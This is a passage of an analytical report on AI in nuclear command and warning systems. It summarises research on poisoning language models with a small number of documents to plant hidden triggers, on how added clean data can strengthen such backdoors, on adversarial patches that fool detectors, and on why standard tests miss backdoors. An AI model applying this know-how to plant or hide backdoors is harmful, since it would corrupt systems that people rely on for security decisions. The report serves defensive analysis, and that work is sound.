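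*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), written for the European Leadership Network, a security research group, compares the debates in the five longest-established nuclear powers. Some Russian analysts want AI throughout the command structure, and some sources mention it as a possible aid to the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. Other analysts worry about its effect in a crisis. The Russian writers broadly agree that people should keep a central role in decisions on nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the Russian government has not promised this publicly, whereas the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some commitment to human control.

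ChinaTalk's discussion with former American officials includes the view that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. That view is about what would suit Russia and isn't evidence of what Russia has built. A learned model would be an odd choice for Perimeter's trigger, given the lack of training data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an opponent could manipulate the inputs of a model trusted with nuclear decisions. If Russia has added modern AI, it would make more sense in the radars and communications around the system.

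### China

China says little about how it commands its nuclear forces, though it says a fair amount about its ambitions for AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. A report for an American military research institute concludes that in a nuclear campaign, the Central Military Commission would most likely send orders straight to the launch units. The report also describes warning satellites and long-range radars that China is thought to be developing.

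China needs fast warning if it plans to launch before incoming missiles land, but has more time if it would retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Saltini notes that governments and analysts suspect China of moving towards the first policy. If they are right, AI that processes sensor data quickly will be more useful to China, and the AI's errors will be more dangerous.

Saalman has collected many signs of AI around these systems. In 2015 a state missile company began using machine learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on predicting the course of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. These are good evidence of research but don't show that any such model is in service. A reported military contract from 2020 was for an AI "early warning platform" that warns of cyberattacks, not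 missile attacks. Other entries are conjecture. The paper's summary lists the DF-26 missile among the systems into which China has integrated AI-related functions, but in the fuller discussion Saalman says only that AI "would" improve its ability to hit moving ships.

The Chinese literature is more revealing about how a state might fight an opponent's AI. In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance could steady a crisis by giving leaders more credible information. They also feared that American AI could track mobile missile launchers well enough to threaten China's ability to retaliate. They suggested that the defender could attack or deceive the opponent's sensors, or use adversarial networks, a technique in which one model learns to fool another. This last idea is close to an evasion attack,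 and it would be used to protect the defender's ability to retaliate. The two academics do not speak for the Chinese military, but by 2018 Chinese specialists were openly discussing deceiving a rival's AI as a form of nuclear defence.

China's official position has become vaguer. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The white paper published a year later refers only to human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Saltini found an informal consensus among Chinese scholars and some officers that AI will not replace people in strategic decisions, but this is a prediction by people who may not know what the military is building.

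### Britain and France

The British and French governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but neither has publicly described the software this promise covers. Saltini found Britain fairly open about military AI in general. British official documents describe AI that combines intelligence data, spots targets and helps commanders to plan. They contain little about nuclear weapons beyond the commitment to human political control, so it is only an inference that the nuclear force uses AI in these ways.

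Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. A submarine that an enemy cannot find does not have to fire within minutes, so Britain has less reason than Russia or the United States to use AI to speed up its warning of an attack. Secure communication with the submarine matters more, and Saltini considers it a likely use of AI.

In France, official discussion of military AI hardly mentions nuclear weapons. Saltini attributes this to a conservative tradition in French debate about deterrence and to a belief that the technology is still too immature for doctrine. French concern is mainly about other states relying on AI too heavily. Saltini's list of measures for making French forces resilient includes the ability to keep operating without AI in an extreme situation. That would be a sound defence against most attacks on a model, provided crews practise it.

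### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India has published an outline of its nuclear command system. A 2003 government statement, which Saalman summarises, gives a Political Council under the prime minister the sole power to authorise nuclear use and mentions alternative chains of command for retaliation. But a long official report from 2022 on AI in Indian defence does not contain the word "nuclear". Citing interviews from 2018, Saalman writes that Indian envoys to the United Nations showed a "concerted refusal" to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.

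Industry and media reports suggest that India uses AI in the production of its nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. Saalman also lists AI hardware from the French company Thales on India's Rafale fighters. If these reports are right, an attacker might find it easier to reach India's programme through a factory or foreign supplier than through its command network. The reports don't show that AI has any part in warning or launch decisions.

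There is almost nothing to assess for the remaining three states. Pakistan has called since 2013 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but outsiders cannot infer from this what software its nuclear forces use. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly give assurances about the AI in them. Its use of AI in conventional targeting is well known, but this does not show whether its nuclear forces use AI.

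North Korea has come closest to announcing an automated nuclear launch system. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the forces' command system. The law doesn't mention machines, and Kim Jong Un could carry it out by giving officers standing orders.

The table applies the same caution as the American evidence required, where a stated intention proved much less than a confirmed use.

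| State | Official position | Independent evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No public pledge of human control | Former officials' accounts of Perimeter and the 1984 test | High that Perimeter existed; low on its present state and any AI in it |
| China | Human control, in wording that has varied | Research papers, contracts and foreign studies | Fairly high on research; low on use in nuclear command |
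| Britain | Human political control | Experts' views on possible uses | Low |
| France | Humans will always have a role | A few independent analyses | Low |
| India | Political control of nuclear use; nothing specific on AI | Industry reports of AI in production and on aircraft | Moderate for production; very low for command |
| Pakistan | Opposes fully autonomous weapons | Almost none on nuclear AI | Very low |
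| Israel | Does not acknowledge nuclear weapons | Conventional uses only | Very low |
| North Korea | "Automatic" retaliation in law | None on the software | Very low |

### Reasons to hide automation and reasons to fake it

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, as the owners of the doomsday machine do in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the secrecy makes the machine useless. One reason, according to Thompson as quoted by The Dish, was fear that the Americans would find a way to disable it. If Perimeter was also partly meant to calm Soviet leaders, the Americans did not need to know about it for that purpose.

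A government today may also stay silent because it has promised human control or fears that a rival would respond by automating too. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that even a state that wanted to prove it had an automated system would be unlikely to show anyone the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

Other states may want to claim automation that they lack. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. A machine would not take that destruction into account unless somebody had programmed it to. A leader who appears to have handed the decision to a machine may therefore gain some leverage, and a bluff would bring that leverage without the danger of an accident. However, if a government is caught bluffing, others will be less likely to believe its next claim.

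A bluff also carries a risk for the state that makes it, because a rival that believes the machine exists has a strong reason to look for it by breaking into that state's real command networks.

### What an automated threat does to its audience

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the effect of such a threat in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

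The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and each read a single version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording. It left out a sentence in the automated version that gave the computer the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament. Because there were so few participants, the researchers showed every MP both versions, in random order.

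In the first study, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also less willing to defy the threat, with 20 per cent strongly opposing the use of missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent in the other group. The second study also found that automation made the threat more believable. It estimated that automation made people more willing to back down too, but this effect was not statistically significant.

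The MPs reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more believable to them. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support military action when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with whoever or whatever would decide, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

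The effects are modest. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public still supported crossing Putin's line, whichever version they read. The scenario also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. Getting that confirmation would be the main difficulty in a real crisis, and without it many respondents might have suspected a bluff. MPs answering a questionnaire about 2030 are also under much less pressure than ministers would be during a nuclear threat to London.

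In the first study, the public rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely under automation, while the MPs saw no significant difference. If politicians really are less worried about accidents than the public, fear of a malfunction may restrain them less than one would hope. The survey included no question about whether Britain should try to sabotage the Russian system, although a government facing such a threat would surely consider it.

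### Guessing at the other side's system

A government that tried to disarm a rival might begin by cutting the rival's communications. This would prevent a launch by a force that waits for orders, but once Perimeter has been switched on, loss of communications is one of its conditions for a launch. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of system the rival has can't tell whether the operation would disarm the rival or bring retaliation closer. As Blair describes Perimeter, loss of communications alone would not set it off, because its sensors would also have to register nuclear explosions. But if a limited nuclear war had already begun, a cyberattack meant to contain it could meet the remaining condition.

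Spying on Perimeter also carries a risk. Saltini notes that Russian doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. An intelligence service that broke in only to learn whether Perimeter still works would look much like one preparing to disable it, and the Russians who discovered the intrusion would have to guess its purpose, perhaps during a crisis.

The defender also has to guess what an attacker wants. Schwartz and Horowitz describe two motives for hacking an automated launch system, which are to start a war between two enemies and to stop a rival from retaliating. Defending against one kind of attack can make the other easier. If the defender requires more confirmation before a launch, a forged signal is less likely to succeed, but an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has more signals it could block. A defender who does not know who is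 inside the network therefore cannot know whether to require more confirmation or less.

People may also stop trusting the software. The European Leadership Network ran two exercises with specialists from all five states, in which the players believed that an adversary had added AI to its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many players fell back on traditional systems for warning and data analysis. They were also more willing to accept an AI recommendation when it matched what they already believed. If real leaders behave the same way, which they might not, an attacker who corrupted a model's output would influence them far more with a report that confirmed their fears than with one that surprised them.

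A state can reduce its dependence on these guesses by making its own forces harder to destroy. Schwartz and Horowitz call this the surest protection against an automated threat, and it also gives a fearful government less reason to build such a system. They also favour a treaty against automated launch, but concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. The treaty would make cheating more politically damaging, but military planners on each side would still have to allow for the other having an automated launch system.

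## Experiments that corrupted or deceived AI models

No government or researcher has publicly reported an attack on the AI in a nuclear weapons system. The evidence that one could succeed comes from laboratories, where researchers have planted backdoors in language models and have hidden vehicles from programs that analyse aerial photographs. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called *SABER* to test military AI under attack. On the programme's page, it acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and calls the risks on the battlefield "largely unknown". The possible effects on stability between states have also had little study, according to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026).

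### Backdoors from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team, which included staff of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a chosen trigger phrase.

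The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. Extra clean text gave the largest model almost no protection, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

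The team also tested fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a particular purpose. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. This result is probably more relevant to armed forces, which are more likely to fine-tune somebody else's language model than to train their own.

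The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and to notice. An attacker who wanted a model to play down reports of missile movements would need a subtler backdoor, and nobody knows how many documents that would take. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the further training that companies use to make models helpful and safe. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, although ExecutiveGov's trade article *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents are enough for a language model "of any size".

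### When clean data makes the poison work

In those experiments, clean data did little to weaken the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which the poison hardly worked without clean data.

Researchers told a language model with eight billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

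Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every example contains both a request for numbers and the name Michael, so German could go with either. Training mostly ties it to the request for numbers, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same kind of request without any influence from the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the copy acquires:

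share acquired = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share without clean data is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76 per cent. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and the share stays at about 3 per cent however much is added.

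The team also tested a small program that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then fooled the program on those digits almost every time, with or without extra clean data. On the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training, it worked only 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch spread the backdoor to these other digits, raising the rate to 60.5 per cent.

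These results are a problem for anyone who buys data. Suppose a defence ministry trains a trial model on a contractor's delivery and finds nothing wrong. It then merges the delivery with its own carefully checked data, and a model trained on the merged set has a backdoor that the trial could not reveal. The ministry's own data may well be very similar to the delivery, since it would be buying more of what it already uses.

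However, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, on poisoned data they had made themselves. Other studies have found that adding clean data weakens the poison or makes no difference. The Clarke study is a good reason to test the final mixture as well as its parts, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could exploit the effect.

### Hiding objects from cameras, infrared sensors and radar

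The most relevant evasion experiments concern overhead images, because models that find targets use them and because infrared and radar are also the main sensors for missile warning.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested outdoors whether printed, computer-designed patterns could make a vehicle-detection program less confident that a car was present. They placed the patterns on or around three cars and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. In a side street, a pattern on the roof cut the program's confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. In a car park, the results varied much more, from 21 to 75 per cent.

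The design that did best in simulation, strips laid around the car, was less effective outdoors. It reduced the model's confidence by 86 per cent in simulation, but by 57 per cent in one test on real cars and 25 per cent in another. Success in simulation is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work in the field.

Much of the effect may also come from covering part of the car. In simulation, the program's score for detection accuracy fell from 56 to 6 per cent with the specially designed roof pattern, but a random pattern in the same place reduced it to 20 per cent. A plain tarpaulin, which armies have long used, might have some of the same effect.

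The attackers in this experiment knew everything about the detection program, which was old, and they worked at a tiny fraction of a satellite's distance. If each pixel of a satellite image covers 30 centimetres of ground, a sheet the size of theirs would fill only about 11 pixels, which leaves little room for an elaborate pattern. *ColorFD* (2026) studies attackers who don't know the inner workings of the program they target, and observes that researchers still test most physical attacks using altered digital images.

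*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) describes shapes that hide people from infrared detection programs, and reports digital and physical tests. Missile-warning satellites also use infrared, but a rocket's exhaust is an intense, moving source of heat that is much harder to disguise than a person. There seems to be no published experiment on models that recognise missile launches.

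The radar evidence comes entirely from simulation. Synthetic aperture radar, carried by satellites and aircraft, sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated metal reflectors on and around a military vehicle, without assuming, as earlier studies had, that the attacker knew the direction from which the radar would look. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the AI model, the simulated attack succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time. According to the paper, nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on radar.

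Armed forces want software to interpret radar images because people find them hard to read. The same difficulty makes an analyst less likely to notice the deception, so a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard for radar images than for photographs.

Lemeire and colleagues think attackers will like such methods partly because they are stealthy and less likely than a physical attack to escalate a conflict. That may be true for a hidden tank, but it is a risky assumption for a nuclear warning system, because a government that discovered the deception could see it as preparation for a first strike.

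### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers normally test a model on data held back from training. A backdoored image model passes this test because it does as well as a clean one on ordinary images, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes.

A random test is unlikely to include the trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one image in a million, a test of 10,000 images has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Even then, a single wrong answer would lower the accuracy score by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the developers would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake.

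Testers could search for the trigger, but they don't know what it looks like. It might be a patch, a phrase, a colour filter over the whole image or a combination of harmless features. Far too many texts could serve as a language model's trigger for testers to try them all.

A strange failure in a model doesn't prove sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which US intelligence agencies paid several teams to look for backdoors (also called trojans) in varied models. The teams' detectors often raised false alarms on clean models, because these had learned misleading shortcuts by themselves. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted backdoor.

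Testers can at least gather more data on common events. If a model has to recognise lorries, they can photograph another 100,000 in different weather and from different angles. But they soon run out of examples of rare events, so they know least about how the model behaves in the most important cases.

### Training for a war that has not happened

A large nuclear attack is the extreme case, because nobody has ever recorded one. Satellites have observed many test launches and space launches, which provide real examples of rocket exhaust. These launches don't show how hundreds of missiles would look rising together while the attacker jammed some sensors and nuclear explosions blinded others, so developers have to simulate this.

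Less extreme shortages of data are common in military AI. Datasets are often small and sensitive and contain few rare events, according to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), which reports that adding synthetic images to real ones has improved results. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes fictional industrial sites made for an arms-control exercise, partly because too few real facilities of interest exist. Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Lemeire and colleagues list confidentiality among the reasons developers of radar models lack good data, and that lack increases the risk that a model memorises its few examples.

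Synthetic data works less well as a replacement for real data. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two studies in which models trained on artificial images did worse than comparable models trained on real ones. Those images came from a commercial-style image generator. A careful physical simulation of a missile's heat may be much better, but no one can check a complete simulated scenario against a real event.

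If every attack in the training data is simulated and every quiet day is real, the model may learn another shortcut, recognising the simulator instead of the attack. It could then score perfectly on further simulated attacks and fail on a real one. Developers can reduce this problem by inserting simulated missiles into real recordings, though small traces of the simulation may remain.

An attacker could exploit this dependence. Real images for training and testing usually come from many sources, but a single simulator may supply every example of a mass attack. Someone who corrupted that simulator would corrupt both the training data and the test, so the model would pass the test despite its error. This is an inference from how developers build such models, not a documented case. It suggests that a warning model needs at least two simulators, built by separate teams, with one reserved for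 testing.

### What carries over to a classified system

Laboratory results may exaggerate the danger. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attacks that hide objects from military AI. They found many of these attacks infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need to know too much about the target system and use impractical methods. They also pointed to older deception techniques that do not exploit the AI.

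The experiments on cars and radar support this view, because their strongest results assume complete knowledge of the model. An attacker without that knowledge has to practise on a substitute and gets little feedback. For example, a state can launch a test missile past a rival's satellites, but it can't see what appeared on the rival's screens. It would have to use an untested deception at the start of a nuclear war, which few planners would want to do.

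However, this protection is limited because a classified model may contain many public parts. The detection program in Woo and Lee's experiment was a public design, trained first on public photographs and then on a public collection of overhead images. If a military developer starts the same way and adds secret images at the end, a rival can copy everything except the last step. The same applies to commercial language models, which the Pentagon already uses through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov.

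Public data is also hard to check. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. They cite research showing that outsiders could gain control of parts of large image collections because the original owners had let the web addresses lapse. A developer who downloaded such a collection again could receive altered pictures without noticing.

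Attacks can also come through contractors and staff. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a 2023 study of nuclear command for the US State Department, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues warn that many defence contractors are digitally insecure and that attackers have reached systems with no internet connection. They also expect adversaries to try to falsify the datasets behind a nation's AI. An insider can attack a system without breaking in. Reese and colleagues mention news reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of its models. Details are scarce, but the intern apparently had enough access to do it.

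An attacker who gets a backdoor onto a closed network must also get the trigger there. This may be very difficult for a model that predicts maintenance needs, because its inputs come from the owner's own equipment. It is easier for a model that analyses foreign intelligence, because the adversary provides part of its input every day. The models most exposed to a hidden trigger are those that use data from outside sources, including the ones that warn of attacks and find targets.

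Reese and colleagues report that nobody has yet found hidden triggers in real use, and that checks of models in public collections found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. These findings offer some reassurance about crude attacks, but less about sophisticated ones, because the detectors used for such checks are far from perfect.

Distrust may limit the damage in some cases. Players in a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran on AI in nuclear command were wary of the software and trusted human advice more, as did many players in the European Leadership Network's exercises. This distrust would have reduced the influence of correct recommendations as well as forged ones. Wehsener and colleagues also warn that the possibility of poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers, so an attacker might gain from a rumour of poisoning even if the model were clean.

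On this evidence, an attack on a purpose-built warning model is unlikely without help from a supplier or an insider. An attack is much more plausible on a commercial language model that staff use to summarise intelligence. That model may be several steps from a nuclear decision, but the people who advise leaders still read its output.

### Defences and how well they work

The most basic defence is data provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who changed it. American and foreign cybersecurity agencies published guidance on AI data security in 2025. Good records let a developer exclude unknown sources and trace a problem to its origin. They don't help if a trusted supplier delivers bad data, and the homeopathic learning experiments show that testing each delivery separately is not enough. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal the source of the data,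 such as a supplier's standard phrases, before mixing it with other data. This could remove a possible trigger, but they have not tested this method.

Defenders can also inspect the finished model, which is useful when they bought it and never saw the training data. The TrojAI teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis searches the model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow, because the traces of a backdoor are hard to find among billions of parameters. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs a lot of computing power.

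Neither method worked equally well on every kind of model. Detectors often overfitted the examples used to develop them, and a method designed for images needed substantial changes before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than using one team's alone. Teams could often weaken a backdoor once they had found it, but they could not guarantee that they had removed it. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

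This is an argument for small, specialised models in nuclear systems. A model that only classifies heat signals has a limited range of inputs and far fewer parameters to inspect.

The usual defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the examples that fooled it. This improves resistance to the kinds of attack they tried, but not necessarily to others. Saltini points out that making a model more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness can make another worse. A warning model that has learned to ignore suspicious signals may be harder to deceive with a false attack, but it may also ignore a real attack that looks unusual.

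The Pentagon has paid for work on these problems for several years. DARPA's page for an earlier programme on deception, *GARD*, describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target and are increasingly able to withstand defences. If that trend has continued, the 2022 finding that many attacks are infeasible may be out of date. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that the agency had passed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's central AI office. The transfer shows that the research produced usable tools, but not that any nuclear programme uses them.

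SABER is meant to test complete systems in more realistic conditions than the laboratory work, in which attackers typically know the whole model and deceive a single sensor. It is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses, for ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about its targets and will have to consider several sensors at once.

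The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA's news service that there is no well-developed capability for checking the AI systems already on the battlefield. SABER is scheduled to last about two years, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The programme's public description does not include nuclear command or missile warning. A similar red team may work on those systems in secret, but there is no published evidence of one.

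Some of the best protection is outside the model. Saltini recommends that operators keep the ability to return to manual control. The American requirement for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor also helps, because an attacker must then deceive both in matching ways at the same time. The requirement works only if the two readings are kept separate until a person or a simple fixed rule compares them. If a learned model combines them first, an attacker who can corrupt that model no longer needs to deceive both sensors.

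## NORAD's Pathfinder and false alarms in early warning

The United States and Canada jointly run the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for aircraft and missile attacks on the continent. Its Pathfinder program uses machine learning to combine data from hundreds of sensors. It is probably the best-documented use of machine learning close to nuclear early warning.

In 1979 and 1980, false data in NORAD's computers put American nuclear forces on alert, though no one had hacked them. Those alarms, and a Soviet one in 1983, are the best evidence of how people behave when a warning system is wrong.

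### One picture from 300 sensors

Radar picks up echoes from birds, weather and terrain as well as aircraft. Older software discards whatever looks like clutter to avoid confusing the operator, and it may discard real objects too. Pathfinder applies machine learning to this discarded data, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*. It then combines the radar data with feeds from other military, commercial and government systems. It can draw on more than 300 sensors, according to Air Force Times (2021). The models classify objects and predict threats, and operators see the results in a single picture.

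Before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems, and staff in NORAD's regional sectors relayed much of it by telephone. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, illustrated the problem with the example of a gyrocopter, a very small aircraft, that landed in central Washington in 2015. No single system monitoring the capital had detected it clearly. When NORAD fed the recorded data from that day into Pathfinder, the program found it easily.

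This is a weak test because the developers knew what was in the recording, and VanHerck did not say how many false objects the program would have reported on an ordinary day with the same settings. A program that stops filtering out clutter will find more real aircraft, but it may also report more false objects, such as birds.

Pathfinder began as a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the unit signed prototype agreements with the companies Kinetica and Raven Black in September 2019. In early 2021 Kinetica won a five-year contract worth up to $100 million. The design relied on Amazon's cloud service for government customers and on processors from Intel and Nvidia, according to GovConWire, and it let other companies add their own applications. Each of these suppliers is a possible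 route for a supply-chain attack, though there is no public evidence that anyone has tried one.

### Is Pathfinder part of missile warning?

Mishra and Reiner use Pathfinder as an example of AI in the early-warning systems that detect incoming nuclear weapons. Their source is the news report that Air Force Times carried, in which officials talk about air defence and "North American airspace". Their primer also describes missile early warning as rule-based, with human operators validating the results. Pathfinder is therefore good evidence of machine learning at NORAD, but not in the system that detects ballistic missiles.

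The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because the air-defence network would detect bombers and cruise missiles, which can also carry nuclear weapons. Host reported in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* that the Air Force also planned for Pathfinder to connect systems for air, land, sea, space and cyberspace.

In 2020, NORAD's system for watching for Russian and Chinese missiles worked independently of the one that another American command used for North Korean missiles, according to Global News' *Past, present leaders of Norad back new data-driven defence technology*. Officers wanted to use machine learning to connect such systems, but no published source shows that they connected Pathfinder to missile warning.

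In any case, the same person, NORAD's commander, assesses both air and missile threats to the continent. If Pathfinder wrongly showed cruise missiles approaching, the commander would probably take a doubtful ballistic-missile alarm more seriously if it came within the same few minutes.

Pathfinder's current status is unclear. VanHerck said in 2021 that NORAD was "using it today", and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones. The original contract would have run out in 2026 unless the Air Force extended it. A reseller was still promoting a Kinetica case study of Pathfinder around the end of 2025, but this does not show that the system was still in use.

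The Air Force has replaced the main air-defence software. It began installing a system called Cloud-Based Command and Control in NORAD's air defence sectors in October 2023 and had installed it in all of them by September 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The system can take in more than 750 radar feeds, as The War Zone's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month* reported. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes its output as a single fused air picture "with automated decision aids", but doesn't specify whether those aids follow rules or were trained on data.

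The company SciTec has since won the contract for the part that combines military and civilian data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SciTec selected to provide data fusion backbone*. Pathfinder may feed this system, or the Air Force may have absorbed or retired it. Either way, NORAD now routinely fuses air-defence data.

### AI in missile warning itself

Most public examples of AI for missile warning are software that processes sensor data, and little is public about learned models on board the satellites. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi does not report that the Space Force has put the software into service.

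In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose a more ambitious program, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. It would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into alerts with a confidence score. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) gives the main requirements. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts should be usable by an analyst who takes part in each decision, by a person who only supervises, or by an "automated" process with neither.

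The request does not mention nuclear command, and missile defence is a more obvious use. Interceptors have to fire within moments, so automation makes some sense there. But the people who warn the president could also use the same alerts, and two seconds is dangerously fast for that purpose, because an automatic response at that speed could begin before a brief fault had cleared.

Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports similar interest in AI for the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Hays goes further and describes a future design in which AI assigns radars to targets and combines their data even while an enemy is jamming or deceiving some of the radars. Hays says that today's radars and satellites exchange data through carefully managed links. Saltini and colleagues assume that warning systems will use AI to reduce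 false alarms and confirm threats faster. That is a reasonable forecast from official statements, but it is not evidence that any such AI has been installed.

### The exercise that appeared on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a massive Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

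About six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that the radars showed nothing either.

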